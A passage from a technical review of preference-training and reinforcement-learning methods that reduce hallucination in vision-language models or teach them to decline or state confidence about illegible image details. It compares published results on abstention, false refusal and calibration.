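Accuracy improved on tables and photographs but barely on MathVision, where image size hardly affects the model's answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the training improves the use of visual evidence more than general reasoning. The answers to shrunken images were consistently longer than the answers to sharp ones, so the pairs also penalize length, and part of what the model learned was probably to stop rambling. Its answers became shorter after training, but this can't explain the gains on questions with known answers, where a model gets no credit for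 leaving things out.

Huang and colleagues ran a control experiment that raises some doubt about the role of the shrunken images. They built other pairs from right and wrong answers that both came from full-size images. For the 7B model trained on tables, the total gain across benchmarks was 10.21 points with these pairs and 10.23 with the shrunken images. The shrunken images helped more with photographs. After training on VQA, the gain was 10.39 points with shrunken images and 8.34 with full-size images only, and after training on GQA it was 12.84 and 9.12. Knowing which answers are right therefore accounts for most of the benefit, and for nearly all of it on tables.

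The paper also says that moderate differences in image quality work best, but its results suggest that larger differences work better, at least within the range tested. When the 7B model was trained and tested on GQA, accuracy was 43.4% with copies at 10% of the original size, 42.1% at 20%, 39.6% at 40% and 38.1% at 80%. Copies at 10% were the smallest tested, so these experiments can't show where the benefit would start to fall.

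### What the pairs teach about a lost detail

All these pairs rely on the assumption that the answer from the better view is the better answer. This is usually true if the model can use the same evidence during training. If it can't, the pair trains the model to state something it can't see. The risk depends on which image accompanies the pair in the DPO loss.

| Pair | Source of the preferred answer | Source of the rejected answer | Image in the DPO loss |
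|---|---|---|---|
| P2-DPO, crop | Photograph and crop | Photograph with the region erased | Photograph |
| P2-DPO, noise | Clean photograph | Noisy photograph | Noisy photograph |
| VisualDeltas | Full-size image | Image at 10% size | Full-size image |

Suppose a street sign reaches LLaVA-1.5 with letters 3 pixels tall. A crop from the original photograph can make the sign legible, so the preferred answer is "BAKERY". The rejected answer, generated with the region erased, might be "a shop sign" or the honest "I can't read the sign". DPO then trains the model to prefer "BAKERY" given the whole photograph, in which the letters are still illegible. For another photograph that looks the same to the model, the preferred answer is "BARBERS". The vague answer is rejected in every pair, whereas raters who prefer specific answers sometimes choose the vaguer one. No pair compares the two names. Training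 therefore keeps lowering the probability of the vague answer and teaches the model to name a shop, but not which one.

The noise pairs carry the same risk when the noise is heavy enough to hide the detail, because the model is trained to give its clean-image answer from the noisy image. If the noise only makes the detail harder to see, the same pairs teach useful robustness. On POPE, the trained model's F1 score was more than 4 points above the original's at a moderate noise level. Zhang and colleagues note that it gave correct answers even when the objects were hard for people to recognize. Those answers could come from better perception or from better guesses based on context, and a yes-or-no test can't show which.

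VisualDeltas avoids the problem because the preferred answer comes from the same full-size image that the model receives in training. The answer can't contain information that the model couldn't get from this image, though it can still contain a guess. If the model declined to read the shrunken table, the pair penalizes declining. This discourages false abstention because the model can read the full-size table, but it could also teach the model not to decline when it can't read a table.

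Huang and colleagues also tested their trained models on images reduced to 10% size, and the gains were often larger than at full size. Training on selected HiTab pairs raised the 7B model's score on WikiTQ from 40.0% to 51.0%. They interpret this as robustness to poor images. The trained model may use the remaining evidence better, but it may also guess where it used to decline, which could raise its score because "I can't read it" scores zero. They don't report how often the models declined.

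### Evidence on lost and unused details

Zhang and colleagues aim P2-DPO at details that a model attends to but fails to use. They reason that a model has the evidence it needs when it attends to the right part of an image but still answers wrongly. To test this, they used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and measured the ratio of average attention inside the box around the right answer to average attention outside it. The ratio rose from 14.7 before training to 18.7 after. On questions where it exceeded 14, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.1% with P2-DPO, but was 65.7% after DPO on human preference pairs.

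The gain in accuracy is encouraging, especially because these questions resemble the one about the sign. The change in attention is less impressive than it looks, because the reported ratios match those of a single layer, the 14th, and the average over all 32 layers rose only from 5.54 to 5.64. More importantly, attention shows which vectors the model draws on, and those vectors may not contain the letters.

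P2-DPO adjusts only the language model, so it can't help with lost details. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, lost details seemed to account for many more of the errors that close-ups fixed than unused details did. If P2-DPO's crops work similarly, many of its preferred answers contain details that the language model can't get from the photograph alone.

A direct test would divide questions by whether a classifier can recover the answer from the vectors the language model receives. If the pairs teach the model to read those vectors, accuracy should rise mainly where the classifier succeeds. If they teach it to guess, the model should also give more specific wrong answers where the classifier fails. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report this comparison.

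Nam and Jeong trained the vision encoder along with the language model, so their method could in principle also recover details that the encoder used to lose. They froze the trained encoder, tested it separately, and found small gains. With eight training images per category, a simple classifier using its output identified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly, up from 59.3%, and the share of labeled image regions it found rose from 34.7% to 35.9%. The improvement on MMVP was larger but still only about 11 more image pairs out of 150, and the language model may simply have learned to use differences that the encoder already preserved.

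In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) separate poor perception from misleading expectations. For each image, they ask about an object that is present, an unrelated absent object, and an absent object that would fit the scene. They also ask a question that presupposes the fitting object, such as what logo is on a batter's cap when the batter has no cap. With objects taken from MSCOCO's labels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered the first three questions correctly 94.0%, 97.2% and 81.5% of the time, but rejected the false assumption in the fourth only 64.8% of the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected it 6.3% of the time.

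These models could usually tell what was in the picture, but the wording of the question misled them. Preference pairs are well suited to that problem, and Khayatan and colleagues report that training on pairs that favored answers grounded in the image reduced it. But their categories don't include an object that is present but too small to make out. The picture is enough to establish that a cap is missing, but not to identify an illegible logo on a cap that is there.

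Giving the reward model better information can also make hallucination worse. LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier reinforcement learning method, gave its reward model captions or reference answers. When Yang and colleagues retested the 7B version, 46.6% of its descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 34.7% for the original LLaVA, and coverage rose slightly. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a reward model that has more information than the trained model encourages guessing. The evidence is weak, though, because LLaVA-RLHF differs from the DPO methods in many other ways.

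### Whether the answers must come from the model

Yang et al. and Zhang et al. argue that preference pairs should be "on-policy", meaning the model could plausibly have produced both answers. This matters for image details because a stronger model or a person will often write things the trained model would never generate.

The theoretical argument is weaker than the papers suggest. For a single pair, the size of a DPO update is proportional to

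$$\beta\,\sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the first step, $\sigma$ is one-half no matter how unlikely the preferred answer is, so the updates that Zhang and colleagues expect to vanish can vanish only later. Yang and colleagues recognize this and claim that the first update raises the preferred answer's probability so much, relative to its tiny starting value, that later updates shrink to almost nothing.

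With $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected answer's probability unchanged, $\sigma$ falls to 1% only after the preferred answer becomes $99^{10}$ (about $9 \times 10^{19}$) times as likely. An answer that started with a probability of $10^{-20}$ would by then have a probability of 90%, so the model would have learned it.

The problem is more realistic for long answers, which can start far below $10^{-20}$. DPO can also satisfy a pair by making the rejected answer less likely, and the updates may then fade while the preferred answer is still improbable. But a low probability for the whole answer can't be what makes a pair useless, because long answers are improbable even when the model generates them. The preferred answers in P2-DPO have an average perplexity of 1.76, which gives a 100-token answer a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-25}$.

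Yang and colleagues also measured how training changed the probability of 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. DPO alone hardly changed it, while fine-tuning followed by DPO raised it considerably. However, the initial learning rate for fine-tuning was 20 times as high as that for DPO. Their measurements of KL divergence also don't suggest that unfamiliar pairs stopped the updates. In the 7B model, DPO produced an average divergence of 0.039 without the fine-tuning and 0.025 after it. If the updates had vanished for unfamiliar answers, the divergence should have been smaller without the fine-tuning.

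Skipping the fine-tuning made the final model worse. With DPO alone, 22.6% of descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 11.6% for the full method, and coverage was practically the same. DPO alone still improved on the original model's 34.7%, so the model learned from the unfamiliar corrections. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the full method includes two additional passes through the corrected answers.

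Nam and Jeong provide the better evidence. In their method, LLaVA writes eight captions of a photograph, and an image generator makes a picture from each. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lists what each picture has in common with the photograph and merges the lists into a short cue. LLaVA then writes eight descriptions using this cue, and the Qwen model picks the best-supported description as preferred and the worst-supported as rejected.

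The same procedure worked much less well when other models wrote the eight descriptions. LLaVA hallucinated an object in 9.6% of its descriptions after training on its own answers, compared with 18.5% after training on answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 24.3% with GPT-5 mini and 25.6% with Qwen3-VL-30B. All three models are much stronger than LLaVA, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

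At least two explanations besides vanishing updates are plausible. First, LLaVA's own rejected answers contain the mistakes it actually makes, whereas another model's contain different ones. Second, stronger models describe details that LLaVA can't see, so their preferred answers may teach it to invent such details, as human captions seem to do in fine-tuning. Nam and Jeong's experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Separating them would require answers from a stronger model that mention only what LLaVA can see.

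Huang and colleagues' results are more mixed. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer the answers of a 32-billion-parameter model to its own. Its accuracy on HiTab was then 67.6%, slightly below the untrained model and well below the 71.9% it reached when trained on pairs from its own answers. On WikiTQ, training with the larger model's answers gave 70.6% accuracy, marginally better than either version of VisualDeltas. An outside answer may do little harm when the model can check it against a legible table.

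A model trained on its own answers may still hallucinate less by saying less. Nam and Jeong's prompt tells the judge to pick as the worst description one with plausible but unsupported details rather than one that is "merely short or generic", so short descriptions will rarely be rejected for being short. Their results leave out AMBER's coverage score, so the fall from 36.8% to 9.6% could include a loss of true details like the one in OPA-DPO.

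### Newer models and finer errors

The most dramatic results all come from LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. On newer models, the same methods achieve less.

| Model | Method | Descriptions with a hallucinated object, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Nam and Jeong | 36.8% | 9.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | Nam and Jeong | 38.8% | 29.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Nam and Jeong | 24.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Nam and Jeong | 26.4% | 23.3% |
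| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | P2-DPO | 29.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | P2-DPO | 39.1% | 38.2% |

One likely reason is that the developers of newer models had already removed many of the easy errors, and the remaining ones may be the kind that DPO handles worst. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) held out 10% of a dataset of 180,000 pairs to track what LLaVA learned. They divided the held-out pairs into four groups by difficulty, using CLIP and another vision-language model to estimate how easy the two answers were to tell apart. Throughout training, LLaVA's preference for the right answer remained weaker in the harder groups, because it had mostly learned to reject obvious errors.

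Qiu and colleagues multiply the reward gap in the loss by a number between 1 and 2, with higher values for easier pairs. The loss on easy pairs then falls sooner, so more of the later training goes to the hard ones. They report fewer hallucinations and less damage to general abilities than with ordinary DPO.

For small details, extra weight on hard pairs could help or hurt. "BAKERY" and "BARBERS" would count as a hard pair if CLIP scored both words as about equally compatible with the photograph. If the encoding preserves the letters but the language model doesn't use them, more training on that pair would help. But LLaVA-1.5 uses the same CLIP encoder, so similar scores may mean that the encoding doesn't preserve the letters. In that case, the extra weight would only train the model to guess.

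## Experiments that train models to decline or state doubt from examples

Developers can also make "I can't tell" the preferred answer. A few thousand such examples can make a model decline nearly every unanswerable question in a test. Teaching it to decline because the image lacks the evidence is harder, since the model can often recognize an unanswerable question from the wording alone.

### Questions that the image cannot answer

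*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,158 questions that can't be answered from the accompanying image. Some need outside context, such as a question about why a herd of elephants has gathered by the water. The others rest on a false premise, call for a subjective or philosophical judgment, or use a vague reference such as "the thing". None concerns a detail that is in the image but too small to make out.

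On average, 28 models declined 21.3% of these questions. The rate would probably be higher for unanswerable questions in general, because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer.

For training, they made 5,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response declined to answer and explained why, while the rejected response attempted an answer. They added 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V to discourage needless declining. After DPO on this mixture, InternVL2.5-8B declined 96.9% of the test questions, up from 13.1%. Its accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, barely changed (53.2% before and 52.6% after).

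The side effect was worse in a second experiment, in which Zhu and colleagues trained models only on pairs about ordinary photographs and tested them on questions about a different set of images. DPO made Qwen2.5-VL-7B decline 99.9% of the unanswerable questions but cut its MMMU accuracy from 50.9% to 17.0%. Most MMMU questions are multiple-choice, so random guessing would have scored higher. The model may have begun to decline questions it could answer. With SimPO, another preference method, the model declined 98.5% of the unanswerable questions and its MMMU accuracy was 51.2%.

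### Four training methods compared

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, trained three models on 10,000 examples with each of four methods, then tested them on 900 MoHoBench questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that decline. DPO and SimPO both compare a preferred answer with a rejected one, but only DPO uses a reference model. ORPO combines imitation with this kind of comparison. The figures in parentheses give the share of all responses that refused but also tried to answer.

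| Model | Before training | Supervised | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% (1.8%) | 87.7% (27.9%) | 83.9% (33.2%) | 40.4% (2.1%) | 20.0% (2.8%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% (1.6%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 27.7% (1.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% (2.4%) | 94.9% (17.7%) | 94.2% (22.3%) | 88.7% (24.1%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

The two methods that include imitation led to the largest increases in declining. Imitation directly makes the declining answer more likely, whereas a comparison may only make one guess less likely, and the model can then switch to another.

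DPO's uneven results are harder to explain. DPO multiplied the odds of declining by about 15 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but by only 1.2 in InternVL3-8B, although the two models declined at similar rates before training. DPO doesn't seem to be ineffective across the InternVL family, since Zhu and colleagues got a very large effect in an earlier 8-billion-parameter version. Settings such as the learning rate and $\beta$ may matter as much as the choice of method. Telling the untrained InternVL3-8B to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised its rate of declining to 65.4%, far more than DPO did without the instruction.

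Every version that declined more than 80% of the questions also gave many mixed responses, which declined but also tried to answer. After ORPO, for example, the judge counted 755 of InternVL3-2B's 900 responses as refusals, and at least 154 of these were mixed. Some mixed responses could be useful. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a DPO-trained model responds that it can't determine the purpose of an item on a table, then adds that the item is either a phone or a lamp. But if a model responds that a sign is illegible and then gives the shop's name, the user still gets an unsupported guess.

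Suresh and colleagues found no sign that their trained models declined needlessly, but their checks were easy. They asked each model to explain what was in 176 images, and no model refused. MMMU accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Neither check included questions about details near the perceptual limit, where needless declining would be most likely to appear. The researchers acknowledge that they had no answerable questions matched to the unanswerable ones.

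### Why ordinary training tolerates guessing

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, keep the question the same and change the image. They want to prevent mirages, a term Asadi and colleagues coined earlier in 2026 for answers given as if from visual evidence when the image is missing, blank or the wrong one. They use two propositions to explain why ordinary training on questions and answers doesn't prevent mirages.

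The first compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. If $A$ is the answer, $V$ the image and $Q$ the question, the difference between their average losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^* = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. When people can guess most answers from the questions, this quantity is small, and the loss barely favors a model that uses the image. For 46.1% of the questions in this study, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without seeing the image.

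The same formula applies to a lost detail if $V$ stands for the vectors that reach the language model. Suppose again that 70% of shop signs read BAKERY and 30% read BARBERS. If the signs are legible, ignoring the image adds 0.61 to the average loss. If they are illegible and the rest of the photograph gives no clue, ignoring the image adds nothing.

The second proposition concerns inputs that are missing from the training data. Ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss is the same whatever the model would answer to them. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that would normally accompany the question:

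$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat p(v \mid q)\, dv$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the missing image and $\hat p(v \mid q)$ is the probability of each image given the question. If such a model is asked to read a shop sign in a blank image, it answers as if it had been given a typical photograph of a shop. This averaging is assumed without proof.

Illegible signs differ because ordinary training data contain them, often with captions that give their text. The loss on those examples penalizes the model for declining to read the sign.

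### Training with blank and wrong images

Their method, TIDE, has two stages. The theory behind the first scores each image $v$ by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer $a$:

$$\mathcal{A}(v) = \log p(a \mid q, v) - \log p(a \mid q, \varnothing)$$

The loss compares the right image $v_0$ with $K-1$ wrong ones:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathcal{A}(v_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} e^{\mathcal{A}(v_k)}}$$

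A model that ignores the image gives every candidate the same score, so its loss is $\log K$, or 1.61 with five candidates, while a model that uses the image can reach a lower loss. But the blank-image term is the same for every candidate and cancels, so this loss can't train the model how to respond to a blank image.

When Ahmed and colleagues trained with this loss as a diagnostic, mirages stayed near their original level. The first stage of their method instead uses a simpler loss, which their proof doesn't cover. This stage trains only the connector, so that its representation of the right image is closer to the question's than those of four wrong images are.

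The second stage is supervised fine-tuning. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different domain. The target is the correct answer for the right image and a refusal for the other three. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the language model. It uses no preference pairs, so the results show what a model can learn from examples but not whether it would learn this equally well from DPO.

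Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 new questions, again with four images each. They trained ten base models, some more than once with different random seeds, producing 15 trained versions. The models gave mirages on 45.0 to 88.2% of blank and wrong images before training and on 2.9 to 18.1% afterward. Both ranges are probably somewhat too high, because the automatic judge found more mirages than human annotators did.

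Most of the improvement came from the easier cases. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirages fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another domain. On wrong images from the same domain, they fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. Those images are the most like a photograph with an illegible sign, because the picture fits the question but lacks the evidence needed to answer it.

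The four runs used the same data and settings but produced very different amounts of needless declining.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirages on blank and wrong images | False abstention | Accuracy with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| Seed 0 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Seed 3 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% |
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Seed 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |

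One run of InternVL3-8B gave mirages on only 2.9% of blank and wrong images, but it also declined 44.3% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

These differences mostly reflect how readily the models decline. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted this after training by adding a constant to the score of the word-piece that begins every refusal. On a separate set of 500 questions, this reduced seed 2's false abstention rate from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised its mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. When they set seeds 0 and 2 to the same false abstention rate, the two seeds' mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points.

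A likely reason is that the loss doesn't account for how bad a wrong answer or a needless refusal is. If the model can't tell a right image from a wrong one of the same domain, the examples look alike to it, but half call for an answer and half for a refusal. The loss is lowest when the model gives each response a probability of 50%. If the model always picks its most likely response, a tiny difference between runs can then decide whether it answers or refuses. A developer who wants a particular balance between errors and refusals has to set the threshold separately.

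### Refusal examples are not enough

Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second-stage adapter on different mixtures of examples to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the share of mirages for each type of image, followed by the false abstention rate.

| Training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Blank image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
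| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Fine-tuning only on right images made mirages nearly universal, even though it raised accuracy on right images from 49.0% to 56.2%.

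The fourth row, where the model learned the same refusal sentence from unanswerable questions about the right images, comes closest to MoHoBench training. Its mirage rate over all blank and wrong images was 77.3%, which is better than the 96.4% after training on right images alone but much worse than the untrained model's 44.7%. After training on all four kinds of image, the rate was 6.1%. Two more training seeds gave similar results. Training on an existing dataset for teaching models to reject false premises about an image gave a rate of 73.9%, little better than training on the unanswerable questions.

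A model can learn to decline unanswerable questions by recognizing how they are worded. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a fine-tuned model explains that a question "falls under the category of subjective or philosophical questions". That is a sensible reason to decline, but wording won't help with a question about a sign, which is worded the same whether or not the sign is legible. If the question stays the same and only the image changes, the model has to use the image to decide.

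The wrong images didn't need careful selection. Two random training images worked as well as one from the same domain and one from another, with a mirage rate of 5.8%. But a model trained with only right and blank images declined for every blank image and almost never for a wrong one. Examples of missing images may therefore not teach a model to decline when a detail is merely too small.

The first stage contributed little in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the 500-question set, both stages together gave 6.0% mirages and 29.2% false abstention, compared with 6.1% and 22.2% for the second stage alone. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, both stages together gave somewhat fewer mirages than the adapter alone (5.2% compared with 7.3%). The full method didn't improve accuracy on HallusionBench, so it seems to affect when the model answers more than how well it perceives images.

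### Blurred images

A much simpler system can catch many wrong images. Ahmed and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to block questions that didn't fit the picture. The untrained Qwen model behind this filter had a mirage rate of 6.0%, the same as TIDE, but the filter kept fewer correct answers. Such a filter is unlikely to detect an illegible sign, because a question about a shop sign fits a photograph of a shopping street.

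The blur test is therefore the most relevant part of the study. Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the correct images with increasing amounts of blur. As blur increased, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 22.2% to 74.8% with the second-stage adapter, and from 29.2% to 63.0% with both stages. The untrained model's rate rose much less. Covering the center of the image had a similar effect.

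This test pairs the question with the right image and changes only how visible the evidence is, as resizing does when it shrinks a sign. The training data contained no examples of declining because of blur, so the model had generalized from missing evidence to degraded evidence.

Degrading an image doesn't automatically make a model decline more often. When Zhu and colleagues added random noise to MoHoBench images, the five models they tested generally declined less often. They suggest that the models could still make out enough of the picture to seem to understand it. Reducing the contrast made some models decline less often and others more often. These questions were unanswerable even with clean images, so the experiment shows how image quality affects how often models decline but doesn't test whether they notice the loss of a particular detail.

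In the blur test, Ahmed and colleagues counted declining on a blurred image as neither right nor wrong, because some questions can still be answered. Their figures therefore can't show whether the model declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong. They also ran the test on one model with one training seed, and the adapter already declined more than a fifth of the questions about sharp images.

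Blur also affects the whole picture, so a model could learn to decline whenever an image looks poor overall. That wouldn't help with a tiny sign in a sharp photograph. Covering the center changes only part of the picture, but a large patch there is easy to notice. A closer test would shrink only the sign and, at each size, compare how often the model declines with how often its answers are right.

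### Declining what the model gets wrong

Nobody can see details in a blank image, but a detail the model has lost may still be obvious to the person who labels the training data. Early datasets of unanswerable visual questions relied on human judgment. *UNK-VQA* (2023) altered existing questions and images and had human annotators check the results. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) wrote "I don't know" answers for questions to which people had replied "not sure" or "no way to know". Human judgment can identify details that people can't see, but it misses those that only the model can't see.

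An alternative from work on text models is to teach a model to decline questions when it doesn't know the answer. *R-Tuning* (2023) trained LLaMA-7B this way, and the model then refused 96.6% of the questions in one unanswerable set, compared with 18.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing the Line*, extend this idea to what a model can perceive. They ask a model each question several times and use the share of correct answers as its confidence $c$. At 80% or more, the question counts as known. Below a lower threshold it counts as unknown, and between the two it counts as mixed. Known questions yield pairs in which the correct answer beats declining. Unknown ones yield pairs in which declining beats a wrong answer. For mixed questions, both the correct answer and declining beat a wrong answer, and the loss weights the two pairs by confidence:

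$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[c\, f(\text{correct} \succ \text{wrong}) + (1-c)\, f(\text{decline} \succ \text{wrong})\big]$$

Here $f$ is the logarithm inside the ordinary DPO loss. Wang and colleagues also add unanswerable questions, some made using mismatched images and others written by GPT-4o. They report that models declined more appropriately without becoming noticeably less helpful. Their score uses the common scheme of 1, 0 and −1, which puts Chow's threshold at 50%.

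This method suits lost details better than human labels do, because the model's own failures determine when it should decline. But asking repeatedly about a single photograph can't show whether the model read the sign or made the same guess each time. Suppose a model answers "BAKERY" for every illegible sign, and 70% of the signs say BAKERY. It gets those photographs right every time, so they count as known, and their pairs favor "BAKERY" over declining. The other 30% count as unknown, and their pairs favor declining. Since the photographs look the same to the model, it learns from the average of all the pairs, which favors guessing.

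The problem is smaller when a guess is usually wrong. A model that reads every illegible digit as 3 would be right on about one photograph in ten, so about 90% of the pairs would favor declining. Measuring accuracy across many photographs with equally small signs would give a better estimate of what the model can read than measuring it one photograph at a time.

Photographs with real flaws can also supply examples. The training data in *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) include 1,703 unanswerable questions from VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked about. Many of the photographs are blurred or badly framed.

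### Confidence that follows visibility

A model that is unsure of a detail can also answer and state how confident it is. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this by adding noise only to the object being asked about. In their example, noise partly hides a steak while the plate and the background stay clear.

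Software finds the object and outlines it. For a target confidence of $c$ percent, it then adds noise to the object in

$$T_c = T_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right)$$

steps, rounded to a whole number. An untouched object gets a target of 100%, and one with the maximum noise gets 0%. The model learns to give the target number when asked how certain someone should be of an answer about the object.

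The targets are based on the amount of noise, not on how often the model is right, so a 50% target matches the model's accuracy only by coincidence. Each step also shrinks the object's remaining signal by the same factor, so visibility falls much faster than the target does. If the maximum noise leaves 1% of the original signal, an object with a 50% target keeps only 10%. At that level, the model might still identify a steak from the plate and cutlery, or it might already have failed at a much lower noise level.

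Zhao and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning, then SimPO. In each SimPO pair, the preferred answer is the target $c$ and the rejected answer is $100 - c$, so a target of 90% is paired with 10%. At 50%, the two answers are identical and the model learns nothing from the pair. Because no pair compares 90% with 70%, the model can learn from the pairs which side of 50% to choose, but it has to learn the finer scale from supervised fine-tuning.

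They tested the models on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. The table covers its hardest set, whose questions are about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. "Correct choice" is how often the model assigned its highest confidence to the right answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correct choice, before | After | Calibration error, before | After |
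|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2-VL | 4% | 72% | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| InternVL2 | 66% | 78% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 28% | 64% | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The gains in correct choices are large partly because three of the models started far below the 50% that random choice would give. Those models may have assigned the same high confidence to both answers, with ties counted as errors. Calibration improved less, and after training the two Qwen models' stated confidence was still off by about 40 percentage points on average, too much for a user to rely on.

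Stated confidence agreed more closely with internal confidence after training, even though the training didn't target this directly. On AMBER's attribute questions, the rank correlation between the two rose from −0.10 to 0.53 in Qwen2-VL.

In tests on Qwen2-VL, fine-tuning alone gave a moderate improvement, and SimPO alone gave almost none. Adding noise to the whole image didn't help either. A model trained that way could base its confidence on the overall quality of the picture, which would be useless on POPE's clean photographs. Training with noise on one object teaches the model to consider the evidence for that object, and this carried over to objects that weren't in the image.

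Zhao and colleagues didn't vary the size or sharpness of objects in the test images, so it is unknown whether this training carries over to small details. Noise is also visible, so the model may have learned to report low confidence when static covers an object. Shrinking a sign until it has 3-pixel letters adds no static. Training on objects shrunk to different sizes, with confidence targets based on how often the model identifies them correctly at each size, would match the problem more closely.

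## Reinforcement learning that rewards declining, stated confidence or a closer look

A preference pair records only which of two answers is better. If developers know the right answer to a question, they can instead score each answer the model gives, choosing the penalty for a wrong answer and the score for declining. This works better for questions about signs and digits than for open-ended descriptions, because a program can check a short answer against the correct one.

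### Points for declining

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model responds to one prompt several times, each response gets a reward $r_i$, and training uses the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

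Suppose a model responds eight times to a question about a blurred digit. It names the right digit twice, names a wrong one four times, and declines twice. The table gives the rewards, with the advantages in parentheses.

| Response | Number | Reward only for right answers | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.51) |
| Declines | 2 | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (+0.30) |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 (−0.58) | −1 (−0.90) |

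If only right answers earn points, declining scores the same as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) found that this reward quickly reduced declining in a text model to nearly zero, while the three-way reward preserved it. The three-way reward sets Chow's threshold at one-half, so it favors declining in the example, where only a third of the attempts are right.

Two text studies adjust the reward for declining according to the difficulty of the question. Pan and colleagues keep the three-way reward but add $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of declining, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that were right. For the blurred digit, this raises the advantage from 0.30 to 0.63. The adjustment is zero when half the attempts are right, so it strengthens the incentive to decline below that threshold and to answer above it, without moving the threshold. They first tried changing the reward itself, but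 that shifted the group's mean and weakened the signal for right answers. The final method, TIAR, beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets in a single training run, which is not a clear improvement.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward more drastically. Declining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any response in the group is right, and +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half the questions use the simpler reward for right answers only, so that the model doesn't start declining questions before it has learned which ones it can answer. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

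| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward only for right answers | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Whether this is a better balance, as Gao and colleagues say, depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. From these figures, KARL scores higher than the three-way reward only if that penalty is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right answer. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold is about 0.75 times.

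KARL also seems poorly suited to lost details, because a single lucky guess marks a question as answerable. Eight random guesses at a digit include the right one 57% of the time, and the model then loses points for declining. Lucky guesses are much rarer on the factual questions Gao and colleagues used.

### How a model learns to decline everything

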